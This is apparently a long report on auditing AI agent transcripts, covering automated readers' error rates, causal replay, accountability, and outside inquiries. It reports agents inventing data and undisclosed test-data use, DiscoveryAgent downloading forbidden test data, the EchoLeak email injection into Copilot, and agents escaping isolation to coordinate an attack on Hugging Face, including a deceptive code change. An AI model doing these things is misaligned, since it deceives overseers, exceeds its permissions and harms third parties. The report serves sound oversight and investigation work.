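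| Flaw | GPT-5.4: recall | GPT-5.4: precision | Sonnet 4.6: recall | Sonnet 4.6: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could reach the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| The agent could pass by guessing | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| A tool or the environment failed | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

F1 ranged from 0.14 for Sonnet 4.6 on tool failures to 0.74 for GPT-5.4 on guessing. Even the best figure is uncertain, with a range of 0.59 to 0.86, because only 19 of the transcripts that people checked for guessing contained it. Tool failures were probably hardest because commands often fail in ordinary runs, and the models could not distinguish those failures from the ones the benchmark's designers had intended. GPT-5.4 also misclassified the customer's messages in a customer-service benchmark as leaked information, although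 Sonnet 4.6 had the same instructions and did not. A model that has passed a test on one kind of transcript therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

An investigator who runs both models can combine their results in different ways. For answers within the agent's reach, flagging a transcript if either model flagged it raised recall to 75%, but precision was 37%. A stricter rule, which averaged the two models' severity ratings and rounded down, had a recall of 39% and a precision of 64%. The first rule is better for finding dangerous incidents, and the stricter one is better when a team has little time to check flags.

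The people who labelled these final transcripts could see the automated readers' output, which may have influenced them. They resolved disagreements about ambiguous cases by discussion. Mohl and colleagues accept that the human labels may miss some flaws.

### How many transcripts people still have to read

The number of transcripts a team needs to check depends on what it wants to claim. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts must be read without finding a flaw to justify saying that fewer than 5% have one. The arithmetic is the same as for estimating missing log entries, but it assumes that a human reader notices only 80% of flaws. For 95% confidence, 75 transcripts are enough. With an automated reader that catches only half of the flaws, the team would need about 120.

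Recall is much harder to measure, because it depends on the number of real cases. Mohl and colleagues say this requires about 100 confirmed cases. To find that many, people must read about 1,000 transcripts if 10% have the flaw, or 10,000 if only 1% do, in which case the automated reader has saved them no work.

Checking a stratified sample of transcripts takes less work than checking them all. Mohl and colleagues aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and weighted each one by the number of transcripts it represented. Without the weights, flagged transcripts would be over-represented and the flaw would look far more common than it is. Even with this sampling, they confirmed fewer than 100 cases of each of the four flaws.

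Some teams check only the flagged transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues describe a manual check of this kind, which can measure precision but not how many cases were missed. Their counts are therefore best read as examples of what agents do, not as a total.

Once the labels are reliable enough, the team can compare them with each run's result. Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with how common the behaviour is among successes and among failures. If agents cheated only in runs that failed anyway, the cheating did not inflate the score. Showing that a behaviour causes success or failure requires an experiment. In 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their own work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may have helped, but agents may also have had more opportunity to check their work on easier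 tasks.

### Four faults in automated research

Luo and colleagues looked for faults in two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, by setting traps whose correct outcome they knew. They invented a task that did not exist on the internet, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The task was to work out a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others.

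In the first trap, each system had to choose four test datasets from a list of 20 that ranged from very easy to very hard and had uninformative names. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth of the datasets when it could see the best previous score on each one, compared with 18% when it could not. A reader of the finished paper would not know about the other 16 datasets.

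For the second trap, Luo and colleagues gave a wrong label to 20% or 30% of the test examples. A method that had learned the true rule could then score no more than about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test answers in training. They found no such use of test answers, but several scores were still too high. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs and reported a perfect score in three of those five. It had used partial or invented data, sometimes without disclosing it, as described earlier. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. In the run with invented data, the log recorded the substitution and the stated reason for it, which was that invented data made training or prototyping faster.

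The third trap involved two equally good measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to sequences with many colours. Luo and colleagues arranged the wrong labels so that results would look worse on one measure, to see whether the systems would report only the flattering one. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first, even when it made the results look worse. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used measures of its own choice instead. Luo and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and found no sign of deliberate misuse, although a reader who saw only one such paper might have suspected it.

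The fourth fault was the selection by test score described earlier. To demonstrate it, Luo and colleagues swapped the test scores of five candidate experiments so that the one with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A sound system should not have changed its preference. Agent Laboratory chose the original favourite 78.5% of the time before the swap and 43.5% afterwards. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the weakest candidate before the swap, but did so 49% of the time afterwards.

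The table shows the results for each fault from the test mentioned earlier, in which an automated reader looked for these faults with and without the logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
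| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Adding logs and code raised recall from 47% to 78%, but the share of sound projects wrongly flagged fell only from 44% to 30%. The gain is large and unlikely to be due to chance, but the test is a limited guide to ordinary use. Half of the projects in each set had the fault, which is probably far more than in practice. Luo and colleagues also planted some faults in the code by hand, and altered the logs to match, because those faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work. Since the test added logs and code together, it does not show how much each contributed.

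### Errors planted in claims

A more recent system performed much better on a narrower test. DiscoveryAgent, a research agent developed mainly at Stanford, saves a checkpoint after every query, with the question, the result and the state of the work. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) added an auditor, a language model that can search this entire record but cannot change it.

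They took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's final report on classifying variable stars and falsified 25 of them by inflating numbers, removing caveats or claiming checks that had never taken place. The auditor then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the auditor, F1 averaged 96.5% over five such sets. When the same model could read only the report, its F1 was 27%, which agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that little can be learned from a finished paper.

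Queen and colleagues repeated the test on the records of two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent, and the scores were lower. The missed errors help to explain why. The altered report on Kosmos's work gave the share of stars observed in one colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file that held the true figure. The coding agent's altered report left out a warning that the same data had served both to choose the model and to test it. All three audits missed the deletion, because the evidence was spread across separate experiments. Both records contained the evidence needed to catch the error, but the audits that missed it did not put that evidence together, which supports the earlier case for linking each claim to its evidence.

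Some caution is warranted because DiscoveryAgent's developers designed the comparison and the three systems had different claims to falsify. Queen and colleagues checked whether DiscoveryAgent's falsified claims were easier to spot, and its advantage remained after they adjusted for difficulty.

The more important limit is that every planted error contradicted the record, so an auditor could find it by comparing the report with the record. Many real errors are in the record itself. In a genetics study, DiscoveryAgent had treated genes as members of the same family because their names began with the same letters, which makes no biological sense. A report that accurately described this method would have matched the record. A later audit found the mistake, but only by questioning the method, and the 96.5% figure doesn't measure how often an auditor would do that.

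### "Nine times" and "14 times"

Queen and colleagues also tested whether the auditor helps human reviewers. Eight machine-learning researchers had up to an hour each to review an AI-written paper containing 36 planted errors. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the checkpoints and could question the auditor.

| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 |
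| Problems reported | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The two headline figures come from different rows. "Nine times" compares the share of reports that matched a planted error, 42.4% against 4.8%. "14 times" compares the number of different planted errors found per person, 3.50 against 0.25, and is larger because the group with the auditor also reported more problems.

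The direction of the result is convincing, but its size is not, because both ratios depend on a single success in the group without the auditor. If those four people had found two planted errors between them instead of one, "14 times" would have been seven and "nine times" about four and a half.

The comparison is also limited as evidence about records, because the group with only the paper and code was not allowed to use any AI tools. The study therefore cannot separate the value of the checkpoints from the value of having a language model to search the code. A third group with the code and an ordinary AI assistant would have settled this. Even with the auditor, the average participant found only 3.5 of 36 errors. Of the 33 problems this group reported, 19 did not match any error the researchers had planted. Some of these may have been real faults in the paper, and others false alarms.

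### When most flags are wrong

All of these tests used material in which the fault was common. In ordinary work it may be rare, and a flag would then be more likely to be wrong. Suppose a project has 10,000 transcripts and 1% of them contain fabricated data. An automated reader catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Faulty | Not faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
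| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are right. The automated reader is fairly good, catching 90% of the faulty transcripts and wrongly flagging only 5% of the sound ones. But there are 99 times as many sound transcripts as faulty ones, so that 5% comes to 495 false flags.

The same calculation shows how a test on balanced data can mislead. If half of the 10,000 transcripts had been faulty, this automated reader would have had a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. At a fault rate of 1%, the same reader has an F1 of 0.26. A reader with the 78% recall and 30% false-alarm rate that Luo and colleagues measured would do worse. At a fault rate of 1%, it would flag about 3,050 of the 10,000 transcripts, and fewer than 3% of those flags would be right.

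It is also wrong to report the share of flagged transcripts as the rate of fabrication. The project would announce 5.85% when the truth was 1%. In principle it can correct the figure:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. It would fall to 0.4% if the false-alarm rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, and rise to 1.6% if it were 4.5%. Testing the model on 1,000 sound transcripts would establish the false-alarm rate only to within about 1.4 percentage points, so the project still could not rule out a true rate of zero.

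When faults are rare, it is better to have people read every flagged transcript. At ten minutes each, 585 transcripts would take about 98 hours, compared with 1,670 hours for the full set. If the readers judged correctly, they would confirm 90 cases, and the only uncertainty would be how many faulty transcripts had not been flagged. If they then read a random 200 of the unflagged transcripts and found no faults, they could say with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 140, were faulty. They would therefore report 90 confirmed cases and a likely maximum of about 230.

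Planting known faults, as Queen and colleagues did, is an easier way to estimate recall. If the model found 90 of 100 planted fabrications, its recall for such cases would be 90%, give or take six points. Real fabrications may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the figure is probably best treated as an upper limit.

### From a flag to an accusation

In the hypothetical project, a person whose transcript the automated reader has flagged has about an 85% chance of having done nothing wrong. Nobody should accuse a researcher, withdraw a paper or publish a name based on a flag alone. Institutions also should not compare laboratories by their number of flags, because a laboratory that ran 2,000 agents with no fabrication would still get about 100 flags.

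A second automated reader would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, both would flag 81 faulty transcripts and about 25 sound ones, so 77% of their joint flags would be right. The actual benefit would probably be smaller, because two models often make the same mistakes. Both of the models that Mohl and colleagues used wrongly flagged the agents whose task was to break into websites.

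A person therefore has to read the transcript, and should start with the evidence the model cites. In Queen and colleagues' study, the auditor wrongly told one participant that the paper contained a numerical error. After the participant pointed it to a figure in the paper, the auditor withdrew the claim because the two numbers measured different things.

The investigator should next check an independent record. In the hypothetical hospital, if a kidney value appears in none of the agent's logged tool calls, the laboratory's access log would usually show whether the agent invented the value or the scaffold lost the entry. The investigator should also look for innocent explanations in the instructions and permissions, and ask a second person to apply the rubric without knowing the first person's verdict. The researchers concerned should see the transcript and have a chance to explain it before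 anyone reaches a finding. The audit trail should record all of these steps, along with any flags that turned out to be wrong, because the next investigator will need them to estimate the false-alarm rate.

A transcript without a flag does not prove that the run was honest. In the hypothetical project, ten fabrications went unnoticed, and the automated reader looked only for the behaviour in its rubric. Some deliberate underperformance by models has left no visible sign in their transcripts. An institution can report how many cases of a particular behaviour it found, by what method and with what measured error rates, but it cannot certify that the other runs were honest.

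Even a confirmed case establishes only what the agent did. Queen and colleagues' auditor found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, so the team returned to an earlier checkpoint. The agent had broken a rule, but its sandbox had also let it reach the file. The people who wrote the rule and those who built the sandbox would have different things to explain.

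## Tracing a fault to its cause and correcting it

A log shows that one event came before another, but not that the first caused the second. In the hypothetical trial, the laboratory search for patient P0412 timed out, and the agent then used an old kidney value from the letter. The timeout may have been the reason, or the agent may have used the letter even if the search had worked. To find out, an investigator has to change one thing, run the step again and see whether the result changes. Investigators have to test possible causes of the women's low pass rate in the same way, because the tests for bias detected it but did not fully explain it.

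### Why reading the log is not enough

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader of a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. In their example, drawn from a collection of attacks on AI agents, about 85% of the successful attacks reached the agent through replies from outside services. This does not show that such replies are especially dangerous, because about 85% of the classified tasks delivered the attack that way. After adjustment, the data showed no clear difference between outside services and local files.

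Automated investigators also do poorly at finding the step that went wrong. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs and had people mark the step at which each failure became inevitable. A language model that saw only the agents' outputs found the right step in 17% of runs. That rose to 30% when it also had each step's inputs and the system's settings, and to 33% when it could rerun parts of the work. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer method that traces errors back from a complaint or a failed result without rerunning anything. Averaged over five models, it found the right step in 44% of short runs and 27% of long ones. The more capable models were not clearly better at this.

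Faults are hard to trace partly because an error often appears long after it began. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent assumes that a setting is 40 without checking, reuses the number in a later calculation, and eventually gives the user a wrong result. Correcting only the result would leave the assumption in place. Similarly, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) observes that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. If a support agent pays an improper refund, for example, the payment carries out a decision the agent had already made.

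### Listing the rival explanations

Investigators can use a framework to avoid settling on the first plausible explanation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts one from the study of human error in fields such as aviation. It sorts possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and links each kind to the records that could confirm it. "Cognitive" here describes visible flaws in an agent's behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

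| Kind of cause | What it covers | Records needed | Possible explanation in the hypothetical trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffold | System documentation, change logs, versions, settings, scaffold logs | New instructions, or a change in the vendor's model |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | User prompts, retrieved material, tool versions, tool errors | Fewer recent kidney tests among the later women |
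| Cognitive errors | Faults in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Reasoning text, outputs and actions | The agent discounted symptoms in women's notes |

These explanations can be part of the same causal chain. Ezell and colleagues place cognitive errors closest to the harm and treat them as results of the other two kinds. A finding such as "the agent discounted women's symptoms" might therefore be true without explaining why the agent began to do so.

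A security flaw called EchoLeak shows how missing records can make a fault's cause hard to identify. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public reports whether Copilot had misclassified the instructions as a trusted request or had classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those two errors might need different repairs. To tell which one occurred, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

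### Finding when the fault began

The hypothetical team reworded its instructions after the first 900 patients. Version 1 had asked for symptoms of heart failure, while version 2 asked for "typical" symptoms and forbade the agent to take kidney values from letters. The hospital can split its earlier totals into patients handled before and after the change.

| | First 900 patients | Next 1,100 patients |
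|---|---|---|
| Men who passed (group A) | 175 of 500 (35%) | 245 of 700 (35%) |
| Women who passed (group B) | 136 of 400 (34%) | 88 of 400 (22%) |

If nothing had changed, chance would produce a fall this large among the women about twice in 10,000 trials. In successive groups of 100 women, the agent passed 38, 31, 36, 31, 25, 19, 24 and 20. The drop looks like a step, which suggests a single event rather than a slow change in the patients.

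The numbers are too noisy to show exactly which patient the fault began with, so the investigator should list everything that changed around that time. Suppose the audit trail shows the new instructions, a scaffold update and the first patients from a second clinic, all in the same week. An unannounced change by the vendor would not appear in the trail. If the list were long, the investigator could undo half of the remaining changes at a time and check whether the fault persists. Four such tests would find one responsible change among 16, provided that it caused the fault by itself.

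Comparing affected systems with unaffected ones also narrows the search. When Anthropic investigated the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, it found that the faults affected several products built around its models but not the API, which suggests that the models themselves were not the cause. The company still found three separate causes, so a team should keep looking after it finds the first.

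### Replaying with one component restored

The hospital can now rerun the records of the later 400 women under both the old and the new instructions, with everything else unchanged. Each explanation predicts a different pair of results.

| Explanation | Passes under the old instructions | Passes under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The new instructions caused the fall | About 136 | About 88 |
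| The vendor changed the model and has not changed it back | About 88 | About 88 |
| The vendor changed the model but later reversed the change | About 136 | About 136 |
| The later patients or their test results differed | About 88 | About 88 |
| **Hypothetical result** | **132** | **About 88** |

Only the first explanation fits. The scaffold update cannot explain the fall by itself, because both replays used the updated scaffold. Ordinary randomness is also too small to explain it. In the earlier unchanged replay, 8% of labels changed, which would be 32 of these 400. If those changes were equally likely in either direction, the total would rarely move by more than about 11, but the difference here is about 44.

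The replay under the new instructions rules out a temporary change in the model and shows that the replay reproduces the fault, which the labels already in the log can't do. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every causal claim of this kind to come with a measured rate of agreement between the replay and the original run. They tested 24 saved states of a program in which tools failed at random. Restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed a problem. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%, because the snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched.

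In a replay with different instructions, the agent may request a document that it never opened the first time. The hospital can supply kidney results from its daily copies, but it should count separately any replay that requests something nobody saved.

Version 2 made two changes, so the team should also test each one separately. Suppose that removing the word "typical" raises the number of passes to 130, while lifting the ban on letters raises it only to 91. The word is then the main cause. The transcripts might show the agent dismissing tiredness as not typical, in a hospital where women's notes mention tiredness more often than breathlessness. This would fit the earlier replay, in which changing only the words that indicated sex closed about half of the gap. The agent may have read the same symptom differently in a woman, and the women's notes may also have described different symptoms.

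The two replays don't rule out the possibility that the vendor permanently changed the model in the same week and that the new wording does harm only in combination with the new model. The daily test prompts would probably reveal such a change. Even then, the wording would be the part the hospital could fix.

### When a failure has several causes

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats any diagnosis from a log as an untested hypothesis. Its software edits the suspected step, reruns the work from there and checks whether the failure disappears. In tests on a team of agents, it turned 18 to 28% of failed attempts into successes and confirmed or refuted 30 to 60% of the hypotheses. The tests also found that several edits could each repair the same failure. A successful repair therefore shows that the edit was enough, but not that the edited step was the only fault. In the hypothetical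 trial, a different model might also pass more women under version 2, but that would not show that the wording was faultless.

Other failures occur only when two faults coincide. Ezell and colleagues describe how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial on its own. Restoring one component at a time can mislead in such cases. Suppose patient P0412's label rested on an outdated test only because the laboratory search failed and the agent would use an old letter. Removing either fault would have prevented the error, so each seems fully responsible when removed first, but irrelevant if the other is already absent.

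Shah's solution is the Shapley value, which averages a fault's effect over every combination of the others. For two faults, the share of the first is

φ<sub>1</sub> = ½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)]

where v is the probability of the error when only the faults in brackets are present, and ∅ means none. For P0412, v(1,2) is 1 and the other values are 0, so each fault gets a share of one half. In an artificial system where two steps had a joint effect of 0.91, Shah's program estimated their shares at 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated the method only on invented systems like this one. It also becomes expensive in long runs, because the number of combinations doubles with each added step.

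### Correcting the labels and what depends on them

The hospital should stop using version 2 at once. Going back to version 1 restores the women's pass rate but also lifts the ban on using kidney values from letters, so the date check suggested earlier for the scaffold should enforce the three-month limit instead. Before the repaired system goes live, the team should replay the records of the later 700 men as well, in case the repair changes their results.

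People have to rescreen the affected records, because individual labels can be wrong even when the pass rate is normal. Under version 2 the agent rejected 312 women and 455 men. The men need rescreening too, because the agent could have rejected the wrong men even though their pass rate stayed at 35%. At $34.75 per record, screening all 767 again would cost about $26,700. If doctors have already reviewed the rejected patients as part of the test for bias, the hospital can use their judgements instead. Some women who qualified in March may no longer qualify. The hospital should record these women as missed and invite those who still qualify.

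The provenance records should then show which tables, figures and claims used labels from version 2. The comparison between the drug and the control treatment would still be fair for the patients who took part, assuming the trial assigned treatments at random after screening, but it would provide less evidence about women because too few of them had the chance to join. The team would have to recalculate its recruitment figures and any estimate of the tool's accuracy.

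The ethics committee needs to know what went wrong, when it started, how many patients it affected and what the hospital has done about it. In the United States, the Common Rule requires institutions to have procedures for promptly reporting both unanticipated problems that involve risks and serious or continuing breaches of the rules. In the EU, a trial's sponsor must report a serious breach within seven days of learning of it. It is unclear whether a screening fault would count, since the rejected patients never entered the trial. The hospital would do better to report it and let the committee and the regulator decide.

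If a paper has been published, the remedy depends on how much of it changes. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends a correction notice for ordinary errors and retraction for errors that invalidate the results. When an honest mistake changes the main conclusion, a journal can retract the paper and publish a corrected version. A paper on the drug might need only a correction to its account of recruitment, but one that claimed the tool treated men and women equally would probably need replacing. Either notice should give the version of the instructions and the dates, so that teams that reused the wording can check their own work.

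The hospital also has to check that the repair lasts. If it continues screening, it will need to screen about 150 more women to have a good chance of noticing if the pass rate returns to 22%. It can catch the next fault of this kind earlier by keeping a fixed set of old records and replaying them, separately for men and women, before using any new wording.

### DiscoveryAgent's return to Round 5

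The developers of DiscoveryAgent, the research agent described earlier, made a similar repair. The agent was building a model to predict how mutations affect proteins, and the developers had withheld the test data. Queen and colleagues report that an automated auditor traced stored predictions the agent was using to a download of those data, and identified the round of work in which this happened. The team restored the checkpoint from the end of Round 5, blocked web addresses known to hold the benchmark's results, isolated the system's files more strictly, and reran the research from Round 6. They then audited the later rounds and found no further access to the test data.

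This was possible because each checkpoint held the agents' conversations, intermediate results and draft report, while a version-control system tracked the code and data files query by query. Restoring only the files might not have been enough, because DiscoveryAgent carries a written summary of its findings from one round to the next. That summary could still have contained a conclusion drawn from the test data after someone deleted the data.

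The rerun discarded only the work after Round 5. In the same comparison, Queen and colleagues excluded the result from the rival system Kosmos because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet. The final DiscoveryAgent model deserves more trust than one built after the download, but some doubt remains because the block covers only known addresses and the developers checked the repair with their own auditor.

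### Who answers when several parties had control

The replays show that the word "typical" lowered the women's pass rate, but not who should answer for it. Ojewale and colleagues compare AI development to a supply chain, in which failures often emerge where one organisation's component meets another's. They propose shared identifiers so that organisations can link their records. In the hypothetical trial, four parties controlled different parts.

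| Party | What it controlled | What it should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | The model and its updates | Whether the model changed, and what tests had shown about its treatment of women |
| Software maker | The scaffold | Why a failed laboratory search led to no retry or warning |
| Research team | The instructions and the human checks | Why it approved version 2 without comparing results by sex |
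| Author | The published claims | What checks supported the statement about recruitment |

The research team is the most accountable for the women's results because it chose the wording and could have tested it. The vendor's model also contributed if it interpreted the same symptom differently in men and women. The software maker is more accountable for P0412's kidney value.

But a causal share is a poor measure of blame. Chen and colleagues assign a failure to whoever missed the last chance to catch an error they were supposed to catch. This rule helps in repairing software, because a better check would have stopped the error wherever it began. If it were applied to people, the nurse would be responsible for P0412's label even if her screen had hidden the date of the kidney test.

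Many institutions prefer a simpler rule that a named human must answer for all work done with AI. The medical journal editors' recommendations already make authors responsible for any material they produced with it. The practical case for the rule is that a model cannot lose a job, repay a grant or apologise to a patient, and that without a named person, each of the four parties could refer a complaint to the next. People who know they will have to defend a result also have a reason to check it before they sign.

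The objection to holding a named person accountable is that they may lack the knowledge or control to answer for a fault. The principal investigator cannot inspect the vendor's model, may never hear about a change on its servers, and has no time to read 2,000 transcripts. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can predict or control a learning machine well enough to be fairly blamed for what it does. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish later wrote of a "moral crumple zone", meaning that the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

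The objection is convincing against automatic punishment, but much less so against a duty to respond. It is fair to expect the investigator to produce the record, explain the team's choices, and make sure the correction happens. Any penalty should depend on what the investigator knew and could have changed. Approving version 2 without a test would count heavily against the investigator, but an undisclosed change to the vendor's model would not.

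This division works only if the named person has the means to do the job, including the authority to stop the agent and enough staff time to check its work. An institution that withholds these should answer for the results itself. The vendor's part is harder to secure because the vendor may not owe the ethics committee an explanation. The hospital would have to write a duty to explain into the contract before the trial begins, along with a right to see the vendor's records of any change to the model.

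## Opening the record to reviewers and outside investigators

The hypothetical hospital used its own record and staff to trace the women's low pass rate to one word in its instructions. The patients it turned away have little reason to accept that account until someone from outside has read the same transcripts. The hospital would have to choose that person and decide how much she sees, where she works, and who may remove material from what she publishes.

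These choices depend on one another. If a statistician from another university reads the transcripts on the hospital's computers, she can see nearly everything, because nothing leaves the building. If the hospital sends her a copy, it has to remove more information first and rely on her to keep the copy secure. Even specialists have trouble with security. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

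Working on site has a different drawback, because the host's staff may be able to see what the visitor searches for and prepare explanations for the transcripts that interest her. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that addresses this problem for model tests. According to Google DeepMind staff, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

### Six days at OpenAI

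The most detailed public example is the inquiry that Wijk and colleagues published in August 2026. In July, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI. The company let them work on its premises for six days, and they spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They could not search its systems themselves, but they could request more data.

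OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. For that visit it supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web addresses. The investigators raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back in early August. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete. For a third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

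The new selection rule probably mattered as much as the larger number. A search for signs of an attack mostly finds attackers, so it can't show how many agents read the messages and didn't join. With the new rule, the final report could show that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it.

On the third visit, the investigators also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many others. They had misread it as a stage in a joint project. They revised and expanded their report after each return visit, but could not repeat some of their earlier experiments on the full set.

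The hypothetical hospital could unintentionally mislead its statistician in the same way. If it gave her only the transcripts in which the agent cited a letter, she would find many outdated kidney tests but could not tell how often the agent had avoided them. Outside readers should therefore ask for the exact search used to select their transcripts and the number of transcripts it excluded.

The 1,300 transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. When hundreds of agents respond to one another, investigators need to know the order of events to tell an agent that proposed an idea from one that copied it.

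To estimate completeness, the investigators used the sample of 100 messages mentioned earlier and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main board in the week of the attack. But the set contained only a little over 90% of that activity, because most transcripts lacked some of what the agent had done. With a sample of 100, a figure near 90% could be off by about six points. The estimate also covers only one board, and the agents had other ways to communicate. Agents had also altered small parts of some transcripts, and the investigators could not rule out having missed others.

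### Reading with the model under investigation

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on automated readers. OpenAI gave them the roughly $400,000 in credits this required and raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

The automated readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to check. One reader missed a large amount of the data behind a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one run, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first reader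 did not explicitly describe this as deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.

Wijk and colleagues found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. Using a model from another developer would have reduced this doubt. An open-weight model could have run on OpenAI's premises, so that no competitor saw the transcripts. Such a model would still have made mistakes. The investigators are surely right that they could not have done the work in the same time without automated readers.

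The investigators also could not test causes by replay, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They could report what the agents' reasoning text contained, but could not change one message and see whether an agent still joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had called in July for broader access that would let outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, broken out of test environments or faked results.

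### What the investigators could ask and publish

OpenAI chose the period the inquiry would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resemble questions METR had proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company's own investigation was sound, and an ethics committee would want answers to at least those two questions.

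OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning text. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. This is a reasonable way to handle the limit, because readers can at least see which words came from the model.

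A statement at the top of the report also says that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Without it, readers could not tell whether the cuts were trivial or had removed the main finding.

The investigators acknowledge that they knew their report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgement while they drafted it and negotiated redactions. They stand by their conclusions. But rules about redaction can't remove this pressure, which affects anyone who needs a company's permission to come back.

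### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI also published a technical report, which covers some of what the outsiders could not examine. Its account begins in May, when agents in training first left notes for one another in a store of software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop.

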